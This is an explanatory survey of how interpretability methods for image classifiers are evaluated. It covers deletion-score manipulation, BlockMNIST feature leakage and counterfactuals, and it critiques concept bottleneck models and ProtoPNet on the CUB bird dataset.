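Nobody knows the correct heatmap for an ordinary image, so researchers often score heatmaps by deletion. They delete pixels in batches, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important, and record the network's score for the original class after each batch. The score should drop quickly if the heatmap is faithful, meaning that it highlights the pixels that matter to the network. Suppose the probability of the correct digit goes 1.0, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 with one heatmap and 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 with another. The first heatmap is rated better because its average is lower, 0.34 compared with 0.60.

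To delete a pixel from an image, the program has to replace it with another value. Black is a bad choice for MNIST because most pixels are already black. A heatmap that correctly highlights the gap in a 4 gets no credit, since replacing black with black changes nothing, while a heatmap that traces the strokes does well. Replacing pixels with black therefore favours the same heatmaps that the black background makes look good. Random noise avoids this problem but produces images unlike any in the training set, and the score may drop because the image is strange. Blurring spreads the ink into neighbouring pixels.

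The choice can decide which method wins. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three methods on 1,000 MNIST digits. One was the gradient map. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. Kernel SHAP estimates each pixel's contribution from the network's answers to many partly masked copies of the image. Lower scores are better:

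| Method | Deleted pixels replaced by noise | Deleted pixels replaced by blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradient map | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP went from last to first, although both replacements are common in published work. Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched for settings that would favour a chosen method. They allowed three batch sizes, three replacements (blurring and two kinds of noise) and optional rescaling of the heatmap, for 18 combinations in all. The table shows which method scored best with the usual settings and after each search.

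| Dataset | Usual settings | Chosen to favour LRP | Chosen to favour the gradient | Chosen to favour Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradient | LRP | Gradient | Gradient |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradient | Gradient | Gradient | Gradient |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | LRP | LRP | Gradient | Kernel SHAP |
| ImageNet | Gradient | Gradient | Gradient | Gradient |

On the X-rays, a researcher could make any of the three methods win by choosing the settings. On ImageNet, the gradient map had the worst average rank over all the settings, so another method must have won under some of them. The ImageNet results come from only 100 images.

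Tuning the settings for one method alone has an even larger effect. It lowered LRP's score on MNIST from 25.20 to 7.86, which is far better than the untuned gradient map's 20.23 but worse than the 6.80 the gradient map gets when its settings are tuned too. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest averaging each method's rank over all reasonable settings. That leaves less room for manipulation, but it takes more computation, and someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable.

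### Tests where the right answer is known

Researchers can avoid deletion scores by building images in which they know which pixels matter. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made BlockMNIST by stacking two 28×28 blocks in random order. One block contains a 0 or a 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a square patch of lines that is the same for both labels. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the patch changed almost none of their predictions, so they were using the digit.

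The gradient maps of ordinary networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. To check, they trained networks on a version with the digit always on top, and the gradient maps highlighted only the digit. The accuracy of these networks fell to about 55% when the digit was at the bottom, so they had learned to rely on its position.

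They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task. Each example has a list of positions, and the signal, +1 or −1, is at one position in the first half. They showed that, for very wide networks with one hidden layer, a classifier with the largest possible margin can have a gradient that is equally large at every position where the signal could be. In an experiment with ten positions, an ordinary network also gave equal weight to all five possible signal positions, though only one held the signal in any given example.

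Multiplying by the input seems to solve this only because the other four positions contain exact zeros. In BlockMNIST itself, the irrelevant block contains white lines, so the product need not be zero there.

Adversarial training did help. The gradient maps of adversarially trained networks highlighted the digit and suppressed the patch. Shah and colleagues found a similar contrast on ordinary datasets, using a variant of the deletion test in which they trained new networks on the altered images:

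accuracy using only the top k% of pixels − accuracy using only the bottom k%

A useful heatmap should give a positive difference. Gradient heatmaps of ordinary networks did so on SVHN's house numbers, but on Fashion-MNIST the gradient ranking was no better than a random one. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative when k was below about 40%, so the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest. Success on digits would therefore have been a poor predictor of how well the gradient worked on photographs of objects. Because a newly trained network may use different features from the original, Shah and colleagues also built BlockMNIST.

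The plain gradient therefore passed the randomization tests and picked out the correct object in Yona and Greenfeld's images, but it failed on BlockMNIST. Position may explain part of the disagreement, because MNIST digits are always centred and leakage occurs only when the digit's position varies. It can't explain the result with the espresso and the baboon, whose positions were random.

Other researchers have tested heatmaps by changing existing datasets so that they know which features predict the label. Suppose someone labels bird photographs A or B at random, then adds a blue square to every photograph labelled A. Only the square predicts the label, so if a classifier does well on new photographs prepared the same way, a heatmap that highlights the beak is wrong. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) used dataset changes to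 evaluate heatmaps and two other kinds of attribution, and found several deficiencies. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) also controlled which features mattered, and found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight unimportant ones.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tested heatmap methods on images of simple geometric shapes in which the correct pixels are known, using classification tasks that a linear model can't solve. Popular methods often did no significantly better than random heatmaps or edge detectors at finding those pixels.

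Finding an unsuspected shortcut is harder than confirming a suspected one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training images and examined whether explanations would reveal them to a user who didn't know what to look for. They report that the methods they tested were ineffective, especially when the shortcut, such as a blurred background, had no distinct object to highlight. Heatmaps could also wrongly suggest that a network relied on a shortcut. These results undermine the main practical reason for using heatmaps on a bird classifier, which is to find shortcuts that nobody suspects, since a person who already suspects the background can test it directly by replacing it.

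### Counterfactual explanations of misread digits

The gradient's behaviour on BlockMNIST makes more sense if the heatmap is read as showing where changes to the image could alter the network's answer. Drawing part of a digit in the irrelevant block could alter it, even though nothing in that block affected the answer the network gave. Shah and colleagues warn that a user can easily misread such a map as showing that the block itself was important.

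A counterfactual explanation addresses the question of change directly. It presents an altered image that the classifier would label differently, such as a misread 4 with the changes that would make the classifier read it as a 4. Many methods look for the smallest sufficient change:

min over x′ of ‖x′ − x‖, such that the classifier gives x′ the desired label

This is almost the definition of an adversarial perturbation. On an ordinary network, the result may be a faint grey pattern that a person can't interpret.

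*Counterfactual explanations for misclassified images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2023) compares counterfactual explanations generated by algorithms with ones made by people. Participants altered misclassified images, including MNIST digits, to show what would have led to the correct answer. Their edits were larger and more meaningful than minimal changes, and brought the image closer to a typical example of the intended class. For instance, if a classifier had read a 4 as a 9, a person might erase the whole stroke that nearly closes the top, while an algorithm might only dim a few of its pixels.

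A counterfactual's distance from the original image is therefore a poor measure of how closely it resembles a human explanation. But the human explanation isn't necessarily more faithful to the classifier. Someone who redraws a digit neatly shows what a good 4 looks like, which may have little to do with why the network made the mistake. MNIST also makes the task unusually easy, because almost anyone can correct a 4 with a few strokes, whereas few people could redraw a common tern as a Forster's tern.

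### A 2026 evaluation on digits and birds

The cluttered digit images in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* avoid several of the problems described above. Multiplying by the input no longer blanks out the background, and a heatmap can't succeed by always highlighting the centre. An edge detector would mark the added shapes along with the digit.

The paper proposes LAX, a heatmap method that trains a small additional network on top of a fixed classifier. This network produces a coarse heatmap, multiplies the image by it, and learns to keep the classifier's answer correct while highlighting as little as possible. The paper also proposes a score, MSI, that rewards heatmaps whose highlighted pixels are enough for a correct answer and subtracts the share of the image they cover. The table compares LAX with the best result from any of five Grad-CAM-type methods. Insertion,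 the reverse of deletion, adds the most important pixels first, and higher scores are better.

| Score | Digits: LAX | Digits: best other | Birds: LAX | Birds: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.906 | 0.825 | 0.772 | 0.774 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.162 | 0.198 | 0.317 | 0.284 |
| MSI (higher is better) | 0.582 | 0.128 | 0.180 | −0.019 |

On digits, LAX does best on all three scores. On birds, it has a clear lead only on MSI, the score it was designed to maximize. The insertion and deletion tests behind these scores add or remove a fixed percentage of the pixels at each step. When the tests use fixed heatmap values as cutoffs instead, LAX also leads on insertion for birds (0.767 against 0.665), but not on deletion.

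MSI has its own threshold, the heatmap value above which a pixel counts as important. The paper recommends trying several thresholds and keeping the one that gives the highest score, which allows the kind of tuning that Wickstrøm and colleagues warn about. The mask itself could also help the classifier, for example if the added network learns to cut out the shape of a digit. The digit heatmaps have only 8 by 8 values before enlargement, which limits this but may not prevent it.

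The bird test uses 20 species chosen at random from CUB's 200. If a chosen species has one close lookalike, the chance that the test also includes the lookalike is 19 in 199, or less than 10%. The classifier can therefore often identify the bird without the small marks that separate similar species, and a heatmap covering most of the bird may be good enough.

The paper could have tested the heatmaps more strictly by scoring them against the exact pixels of each synthetic digit, which are known because a program placed the digits. It also doesn't repeat the 2018 randomization tests. Its results show that the classifier can still recognize the digit from the pixels LAX keeps, but not that it used those pixels in the original image.

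## Concept bottleneck models on CUB

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first estimates named properties of a bird, such as "red wing", and then computes the species from those estimates, so a person can read them and correct any that are wrong. This is more specific than a heatmap, which can show that a classifier's answer depends on the wing but not whether the wing's colour, pattern or shape matters. CUB is the usual test for CBMs, but most researchers give every photograph of a species the same attribute labels. A model can therefore score well on attributes by recognizing the species first, which reverses the intended order.

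### From image to concepts to species

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a classifier into two functions:

image x → g → concept scores ĉ → f → species ŷ

On CUB, g is a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, with one output for each of 112 concepts, and f is a single linear layer. Suppose f computes the score for "cardinal" as 2 × red crown + 1 × cone-shaped beak − 2 × black wings. If g outputs 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for these concepts, the cardinal's score is 2.4. A person who sees that the crown is brown can set "red crown" to 0, which lowers the score to 0.6. Another species may then have the highest score.

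There are three ways to train the two functions:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to predict the species from the true concept labels.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's estimates, so f can adjust to g's typical errors.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimizing species loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses).

With a small λ, joint training can change the concept scores in any way that helps identify the species, even if the scores then match the concepts less well. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 on CUB.

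| Model | Species errors | Concept errors | Species errors with changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 3.4% | 48.2% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 3.4% | 49.6% |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – | 62.7% |

The joint CBM's error rate on species was only 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. A network that predicted concepts alongside the species, but didn't have to use them to identify the species, had the lowest error rate, 16.2%. This suggests that concept labels help as extra training data, while the bottleneck lowers accuracy somewhat.

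For the last column, Koh and colleagues pasted the birds of each species onto one kind of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for testing. The CBMs lost less accuracy than the ordinary network, though they still misidentified almost half the birds. In training, the background predicts the species perfectly, but it predicts a concept like "red breast" poorly because species with red breasts appear against many backgrounds. Like Waterbirds, the test uses a single known shortcut, and Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on the concepts and on the kind of shift.

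### Correcting a concept by hand

Koh and colleagues simulated a person correcting the model. They picked groups of related concepts at random, such as all the wing colours, and replaced the model's scores with the correct values if the body part was visible. Species accuracy improved substantially after several corrections, most for the independent CBM, whose f was trained on true concept labels.

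The simulated person never made a mistake, and the "correct" values came from the species' list of concepts rather than from the photograph. Each correction therefore supplied a clue to the true species, even if a person looking at that bird would have answered differently. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the results are optimistic.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* also tested CBMs on 36,369 knee X-rays, with the task of grading arthritis from 0 to 3. Radiologists had assessed ten concepts, such as bone spurs, separately for each image. The CBMs were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network, and correcting just two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. These results are good evidence that the method can work outside CUB, and they suggest that the problems below have as much to do with CUB's labels as with the models' design.

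The X-ray experiments also showed a danger of joint training. With λ = 0.01, replacing the model's concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error, apparently because the final layers relied on scores that had come to represent something other than the named concepts.

### One list of concepts for each species

CUB's attribute labels are noisy because one worker might call a belly red and another reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by majority vote. If workers marked black wings in more than half the photographs of a species, they labeled all its photographs "black wings". They then dropped every attribute that applied to fewer than ten species, leaving 112 of the 312.

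If workers marked black wings in 33 of a species' 60 photographs, a majority vote assigns black wings to all 60. The other 27 may show a brown female or a bird whose wings are behind a branch. Labels assigned by this vote are class-level labels, and most later work on CBMs uses them. Image-level labels are the workers' original answers for each photograph.

A simplified example with three species shows what class-level labels do to concept accuracy:

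| Species | Black wings | Red crown | Cone-shaped beak |
|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | yes | no | yes |
| Cardinal | no | yes | yes |
| Common raven | yes | no | no |

A program that can name these three birds from their faces can score 100% on all three concepts by looking up the answers in this table. If a goldfinch's wings are hidden, the program still outputs "black wings: yes", and the test counts that as correct. A program that answered "no" because it saw no wings would score lower. Concept accuracy therefore can't distinguish a model that detects concepts from one that recognizes the species and looks up its concepts.

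A model that recognizes the species and looks up its concepts can get most concepts right even when it names the wrong species, because similar species share most of their concepts. Suppose such a model misidentifies the species in 20% of photographs, and each wrong species differs from the true one on 17 of the 112 concepts. Its concept error is 0.2 × 17/112, or 3.0%, close to the joint CBM's 3.1%. With the 48.2% species error on changed backgrounds, the same calculation gives 7.3%, and the CBM's actual concept error there was 6.9%. The number 17 is an assumption that fits the first result, and wrong concepts can cause wrong species as well as the reverse, so the calculation shows only that a model could reach 97% concept accuracy by recognizing species alone.

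### Accuracy that the concepts can't explain

In their 2026 preprint, Saralajew and colleagues examined where these models' accuracy comes from. They first compared the two kinds of label, which agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs, leaving about 20 conflicting labels per photograph. Counting only answers that workers marked as definite raised agreement to just 84%, so careless guesses aren't the main cause. In nearly two-thirds of the conflicts, the worker had seen a concept that is listed as absent for the species.

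A program that always output the class-level labels for the correct species would therefore match 82% of the image-level labels. A CBM trained on class-level labels matched about 95% of those labels but only 81% of the image-level ones, which is close to what we would expect from a model that recognizes species.

Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers to name the species from the true image-level concepts alone. The best one, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time. With class-level training, their CBM reached 72.6% accuracy from the photographs. A concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, reached 76.9%.

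A concept model could legitimately score above 37.5% using only the 112 concepts. Some of the workers' answers are wrong, and a yes-or-no label for "red wing" omits how red the wing is, which a network could measure. More careful labels for the same concepts might support much higher accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues treat the figure as a reference point and say that accuracy far above it needs an explanation.

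One explanation is leakage, meaning that information about the species reaches the final prediction without being expressed by the named concepts. CEMs have an obvious route for it. In this experiment, each concept had 16 numbers, so the final layer received 1,792 numbers while a user would see 112 scores. To measure the effect, Saralajew and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the concept scores alone:

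| Model and training labels | Full model | From the concept scores | From scores rounded to yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| CBM, image-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM, image-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The CEM trained on image-level labels loses 15 points when only its visible concept scores are available. A linear classifier given its hidden numbers recovers 68.6%, so the missing information is in those numbers. A user who reads the concept scores therefore sees only part of what determines the CEM's answer.

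Ordinary CBMs can leak information through their concept scores. Suppose a model typically scores "red crown" at 0.91 for cardinals and 0.97 for another species. A person reads both as "yes", but the final layer can use the difference to separate the species. Saralajew and colleagues credit Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) and Havasi and colleagues (2022) with showing that such soft scores can carry information that yes-or-no concepts can't. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) proposes separate measures for leakage between concepts and the label and for leakage among concepts, and finds both kinds in CEMs.

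Rounding the scores, a natural remedy, barely helps with class-level labels. It lowers the CBM's accuracy by only half a point in the table above, because each species has its own pattern of 112 yes-or-no values. A model that has recognized the species can encode it in that pattern without decimals.

### Limiting each score to a small patch

Most CUB concepts describe one part of the bird, yet the networks that predict them can use the whole photograph. Saralajew and colleagues used BagNets, convolutional networks in which each feature depends only on a small square of the image (here 224 by 224 pixels in full), to test how much this matters. They trained each network on class-level concept labels, without species labels, and then fitted a linear classifier to its concept scores.

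| Area available to each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy recovered from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ordinary concept scores comes from outside the local patch. With 33-pixel patches, the scores predict species about as accurately as the workers' true labels do.

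The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is harder to interpret. A small patch removes shortcuts but also makes legitimate concepts harder to detect, since a wing pattern may not fit into 33 pixels. Saralajew and colleagues also point out that the BagNets differ from ResNet-50 in more than patch size. Because accuracy falls steadily from 72% to 16%, it has to pass close to 37.5% at some patch size, so the match at 33 pixels is weaker evidence than it looks.

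The effect of joint training is clearer because the network stayed the same. When Saralajew and colleagues added species labels to the training of the 33-pixel network, the accuracy of species recovered from the concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

### Wing concepts computed from the head

Even with small patches, a score might depend on the wrong part of the bird. The 33-pixel network makes this easy to check, because each concept score comes from the single patch with the highest value. Saralajew and colleagues measured how often the centre of that patch was within about 34 pixels of the relevant body part:

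| Body part | Class-level training | Image-level training |
|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so even randomly placed patches would sometimes land near the right part. Both networks' tail and leg scores are no better than random placement would give. The network trained on class-level labels often used the head to predict concepts for the body, wings and tail. This works because the head is a good predictor of the species, and the species determines every class-level label. Image-level labels weaken this shortcut because two photographs of the same species can have different labels.

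The test counts only cases where the part was visible, the worker was fairly sure of the label, and the network had correctly predicted that the concept was present. It leaves out concepts such as overall size, which have no particular location.

Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to and measured how much the concept's score fell. If the score is well grounded, meaning that it depends on the part where a person would look for the concept, blurring that part should lower it much more than blurring something else.

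| Drop in the concept score | 33-pixel network (scores from −1 to 1) | CEM (scores from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant part blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Unrelated part blurred | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| Random area blurred | 0.082 | 0.017 |

Blurring the relevant part changed the CEM's species prediction in 19% of cases but hardly changed its concept scores, so a user would have learned almost nothing from the scores about why the prediction changed. The 33-pixel network's scores did fall, by 0.755 when the blurred part was the head but by only 0.135 when it was another part.

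The two networks can't be compared directly, because they use different scales and were tested on differently cropped photographs. Probabilities near 1 can also understate changes in a network's internal value for a concept. If that value drops from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. This could explain some of the CEM's small drops, but not why blurring an unrelated part had almost the same effect.

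Earlier studies support this. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) includes heatmaps in which concepts such as leg colour highlight the whole bird. Heatmaps can mislead, but tests that alter the image don't rely on them. Saralajew and colleagues cite one such test by Raman and colleagues, in which masking either the relevant region or an irrelevant one changed concept accuracy on CUB by at most 3.5 points. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who found that for eight kinds of network, most concepts had their strongest response away from the correct part of the bird.

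None of these tests measures what happens when a person corrects a badly grounded score. Saralajew and colleagues argue that corrections should become unreliable. If the "curved beak" score is evidence about the species rather than the beak, the final layer will still use it that way after someone inspects the beak and changes the score. That seems likely, but they didn't test it.

### Birds with one attribute changed

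A more direct test is to show the model a familiar species with one unfamiliar attribute, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A model that detects concepts should predict a yellow crown, whereas one that infers them from the species should predict the usual blue one. In *SUB*, Bader and colleagues used an image generator to make 38,400 such pictures, covering 33 CUB species and 32 substituted attributes.

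When prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown, the generator tended to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures at once from the same random noise, one of the altered jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. The generator removes noise step by step. In the early steps, they averaged its predictions for the two pictures wherever the predictions were similar, which passed the yellow crown to the jay. They gradually reduced the averaging so that the pictures developed separately, and discarded the picture of the other bird.

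The test covered the 17 substituted attributes that are among the usual 112 concepts. The joint CBM had a concept accuracy of 96.9% on CUB but detected the new attribute in only 34.3% of the generated pictures. The best model, a concept embedding model (CEM), detected it in 45.7%, while people chose the new attribute in 94.0%.

Bader and colleagues describe all the models as worse than random chance, which they put at 50%. That baseline is right only for a model that outputs "yes" half the time, and most attributes are absent from most birds. The results for the removed attribute, such as the jay's blue crown, allow a fairer comparison. If a model outputs "yes" with probability q regardless of the picture, it detects the new attribute with probability q and correctly rejects the removed one with probability 1 − q, so the two percentages add up to 100 for any q.

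| Model | New attribute detected | Removed attribute rejected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 34.3% | 54.0% | 88.3 |
| Independent CBM | 40.8% | 51.6% | 92.4 |
| Joint CBM, image-level labels | 27.1% | 67.1% | 94.2 |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 100% | 100.4 |
| CEM | 45.7% | 87.2% | 132.9 |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 190.8 |

By this measure the CEM is clearly better than chance, although it misses more than half of the new attributes. The separate networks almost always predict "no", yet they score 79.4% on CUB. A model may therefore reach about 80% accuracy on CUB concepts without any ability to detect them.

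The joint CBM does worse than the "below chance" label suggests, because it predicts the removed attribute more often (in 46% of the pictures) than the new one (34%). Species recognition would produce this result. Guessing by frequency could also produce it, with a sum below 100, if the removed attributes are more common in CUB than the new ones. In either case, the result is no evidence that the CBM detected the substitution.

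The CEM's result may not hold for other CEMs. That model's concept accuracy on CUB was 81.3%, whereas the CEM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on class-level labels reached 94.9%. The two must have been trained quite differently, and the more accurate one might do better or worse on the altered birds.

### How far to trust the generated pictures

Models trained on photographs might fail on these pictures because they are computer-generated. The best control would be to test the same CBMs on generated birds with no attribute changed, but Bader and colleagues don't report that test. They did check that an ordinary species classifier could identify unaltered generated birds, and kept only the 33 species it always identified correctly. Generated pictures can therefore preserve the features that at least this classifier needs to recognize a species.

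The new attributes are unusually clear in the pictures. For each combination of bird and attribute, Bader and colleagues made 500 pictures and kept the 50 that a vision-language model scored highest for the new attribute. Volunteers then checked a sample and judged 98.9% of the labels correct for the 17 attributes used with CBMs. Selecting the clearest pictures should have made the test easier. The rest of the bird was preserved less reliably. For six of the 33 species, the volunteers recognized the original bird in at most half of the pictures. This matters little for detecting a yellow crown, but it makes it harder to say that only one attribute has changed.

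The results for general vision-language models complicate the explanation. These models had to choose one attribute from a group, such as crown colours, or answer "none".

| Model | New attribute chosen | Removed attribute not chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9.3% | 90.7% |
| CLIP, smaller version | 39.2% | 73.1% |
| SigLIP, larger version | 45.7% | 81.7% |
| EVA-CLIP | 46.8% | 77.6% |
| People | 92.4% | 97.3% |

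The models chose the new attribute four to five times as often as chance, but they also chose the removed one at two to three times the chance rate. They had not been trained on CUB's class-level labels, so those labels can't be the only cause of these errors. The models may have similarly learned to associate blue jays with blue crowns from captions on the web. They may also be poor at naming bird parts in general, as InternVL3 was when asked about tail shapes.

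Together, SUB and the blurring and patch tests on real photographs are strong evidence that concept scores often depend on the species. SUB's results alone could more easily be explained by its use of generated images.

### Why label agreement is 57.5% or 82%

Bader and colleagues report that CUB's image-level labels agree with its class-level labels only 57.5% of the time, while Saralajew and colleagues found 82% agreement. The figures are compatible because they cover different sets of labels. The 57.5% figure covers the 17 attributes and appears to include, for each attribute, only photographs of species listed as having it. The 82% figure covers all 112 concepts and includes the many cases where both labels mark the concept as absent.

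The effect appears in Bader and colleagues' own results, where agreement over all pairs is 79.4% for the attributes in SUB and 82.5% for the full set of concepts. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 pairs are "yes" on the species' list and the workers agree with 57.5% of them, or 115. If they also agree with 679 of the 800 "no" labels, the total is 794 matches, or 79.4%.

The lower figure is more informative for judging whether a reported concept is visible. Even when a model correctly predicts that a species has a spotted breast, the worker who described the photograph may well not have marked one. A majority vote needs only slightly more than half the photographs, so 57.5% is not far above the lowest value the procedure would normally allow.

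### Concepts that are hard to learn and lists that are too long

A CBM makes sense if the concepts are easier to recognize than the species. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that the concepts in CUB are harder to recognize. They used average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images with a property above images without it. The median was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

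The gap is probably exaggerated. The species scores came from a trained CBM, while the concept scores came from linear classifiers on top of a smaller network trained only on ImageNet. To make scores for common and rare properties comparable, Ramaswamy and colleagues also calculated every score as if only one image in 200 had the property. Suppose a detector finds 80% of red wings and wrongly detects them on 10% of other birds. If one bird in five has red wings, 67% of its detections are correct, but if only one in 200 does, just 4% are. So a score of 2.3% doesn't mean the concept is almost undetectable.

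Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran experiments on indoor and outdoor scenes. When they explained the same scene classifier with concepts from two different image collections, the explanations changed. Explanations from one collection linked hockey arenas to grandstands and ice rinks, while those from the other linked them to playthings and roads. This problem doesn't show up on CUB because the concept labels belong to the same photographs that the classifier is trained and tested on. When they retrained a network's last layer to imitate the classifier being explained, the network matched 89% of the classifier's predictions on CUB, but only 64% and 76% on the two scene collections.

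They also asked 125 online workers to mark which concepts were present in pictures of scenes and then guess which of four answers the classifier had given.

| Explanation | Concepts present that people found | Correct guesses | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 72% | 65% | 17 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61% | 63% | 28 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 57% | 64% | 46 seconds |
| Ten example pictures, no concepts | – | 60% | 12 seconds |

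The five-point advantage of eight concepts over example pictures could easily be chance, since each of those two groups had only 25 people and their results varied widely. Most participants preferred between 8 and 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64, the longest list offered. Bird experts might tolerate a longer list, but checking all 112 concepts in a CUB model by hand would take a long time.

### When leakage is useful, and what might reduce it

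In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues against eliminating all leakage, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete and a model limited to them can't be accurate. If two terns differ mainly in a shade of grey that no concept describes, a model without leakage has to guess between them. He proposes a training objective that allows this benign leakage while keeping the model responsive to corrections.

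This is a good argument for letting a model use more than its named concepts, but it doesn't justify presenting those concepts as the reason for a prediction. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be harmless, but want to know where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. On CUB, a wing score computed from the bird's head would mislead a user even if it made the model more accurate.

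Koh and colleagues suggested adding an explicit path from the image to the label that bypasses the concepts, so that a user could measure how much the prediction depends on the concepts and how much on this path. But correcting "red wing" might then not change the predicted label, because the added path may already carry the wing's colour.

Other fixes try to tie each concept to the correct part of the image. Saralajew and colleagues describe methods that compare image regions with learned examples of a concept, sometimes using CLIP to find the region. One of the newest methods, by Colamonaco and colleagues, first divides an image into parts, but on CUB it treats the whole photograph as a single part, so it doesn't separate the wing from the head.

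Image-level labels address the cause more directly, since a model can't predict them all by recognizing the species. Training on them made the 33-pixel network use the body much more often for body concepts. But the joint CBM trained on them still detected only 27% of the substituted attributes in SUB, and labels from a single worker are noisy. If several workers labeled the attributes, as they did the body parts, researchers could test much better whether concept models can work as intended.

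## Prototype explanations on CUB and tests with human users

Concept bottleneck models need attribute labels, which cause much of their trouble on CUB. Part-prototype models, which match parts of a photograph to patches from training photographs, need only species labels. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known of these models, and tested it on CUB and on photographs of cars. Anyone can compare two patches, but the similarity a person notices may not be the one the model measured.

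### How ProtoPNet scores a species

ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet turns the photograph into a feature map, a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version.
2. The model calculates the distance between each cell z and each prototype p, which is a list of the same length. Each species has ten prototypes, so there are 2,000 for CUB.
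3. It converts the distances into similarities and keeps the highest one for each prototype.
4. A linear layer multiplies these 2,000 similarities by weights and adds them up to give each species a score.

The similarity for one prototype is:

max over z of ln[ (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) ]

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7 and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, so a few close matches can dominate the score. In one example, a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.95 against a head prototype of its own species and 1.45 against one of Brewer's sparrow.

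Training has three stages. Chen and colleagues first fix the final weights at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others, then train the features and prototypes together to minimize:

species loss + λ₁ · D(own species) − λ₂ · D(other species)

D is the squared distance from the closest cell to the closest prototype, averaged over the training images. The second stage, called projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species, so that every prototype has a photograph to display. The final stage retrains the last layer and pushes its negative weights towards zero, so that the explanation consists mainly of evidence for a species.

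Projection moves the prototypes, which could change the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only slightly and the species outscores the runner-up by a large enough margin. With ten prototypes per species, their formula requires a margin of at least 20 ln 2, or about 13.9. In their woodpecker example, the head match scored 6.5 and the wing match 4.4, so the required margin is equal to two or three strong matches.

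To display a match, the program enlarges the 7×7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and draws a rectangle around the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. The rectangle marks the matching cell's position, but in a deep network one cell can depend on most or all of the image, as the patch-size tests of concept models showed. Pixels outside the rectangle may therefore have produced part of the score. Elhadri and colleagues list inaccurate displays of prototypes among the obstacles to interpreting these models.

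### Accuracy on photographs cropped to the bird

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues used CUB's bounding boxes to crop both the training and the test photographs. This removed most of the background before the model could learn to rely on it. They also trained three models on full photographs.

| Base network | ProtoPNet, cropped | Ordinary network, cropped | ProtoPNet, full photographs |
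|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | – |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | 72.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | – |
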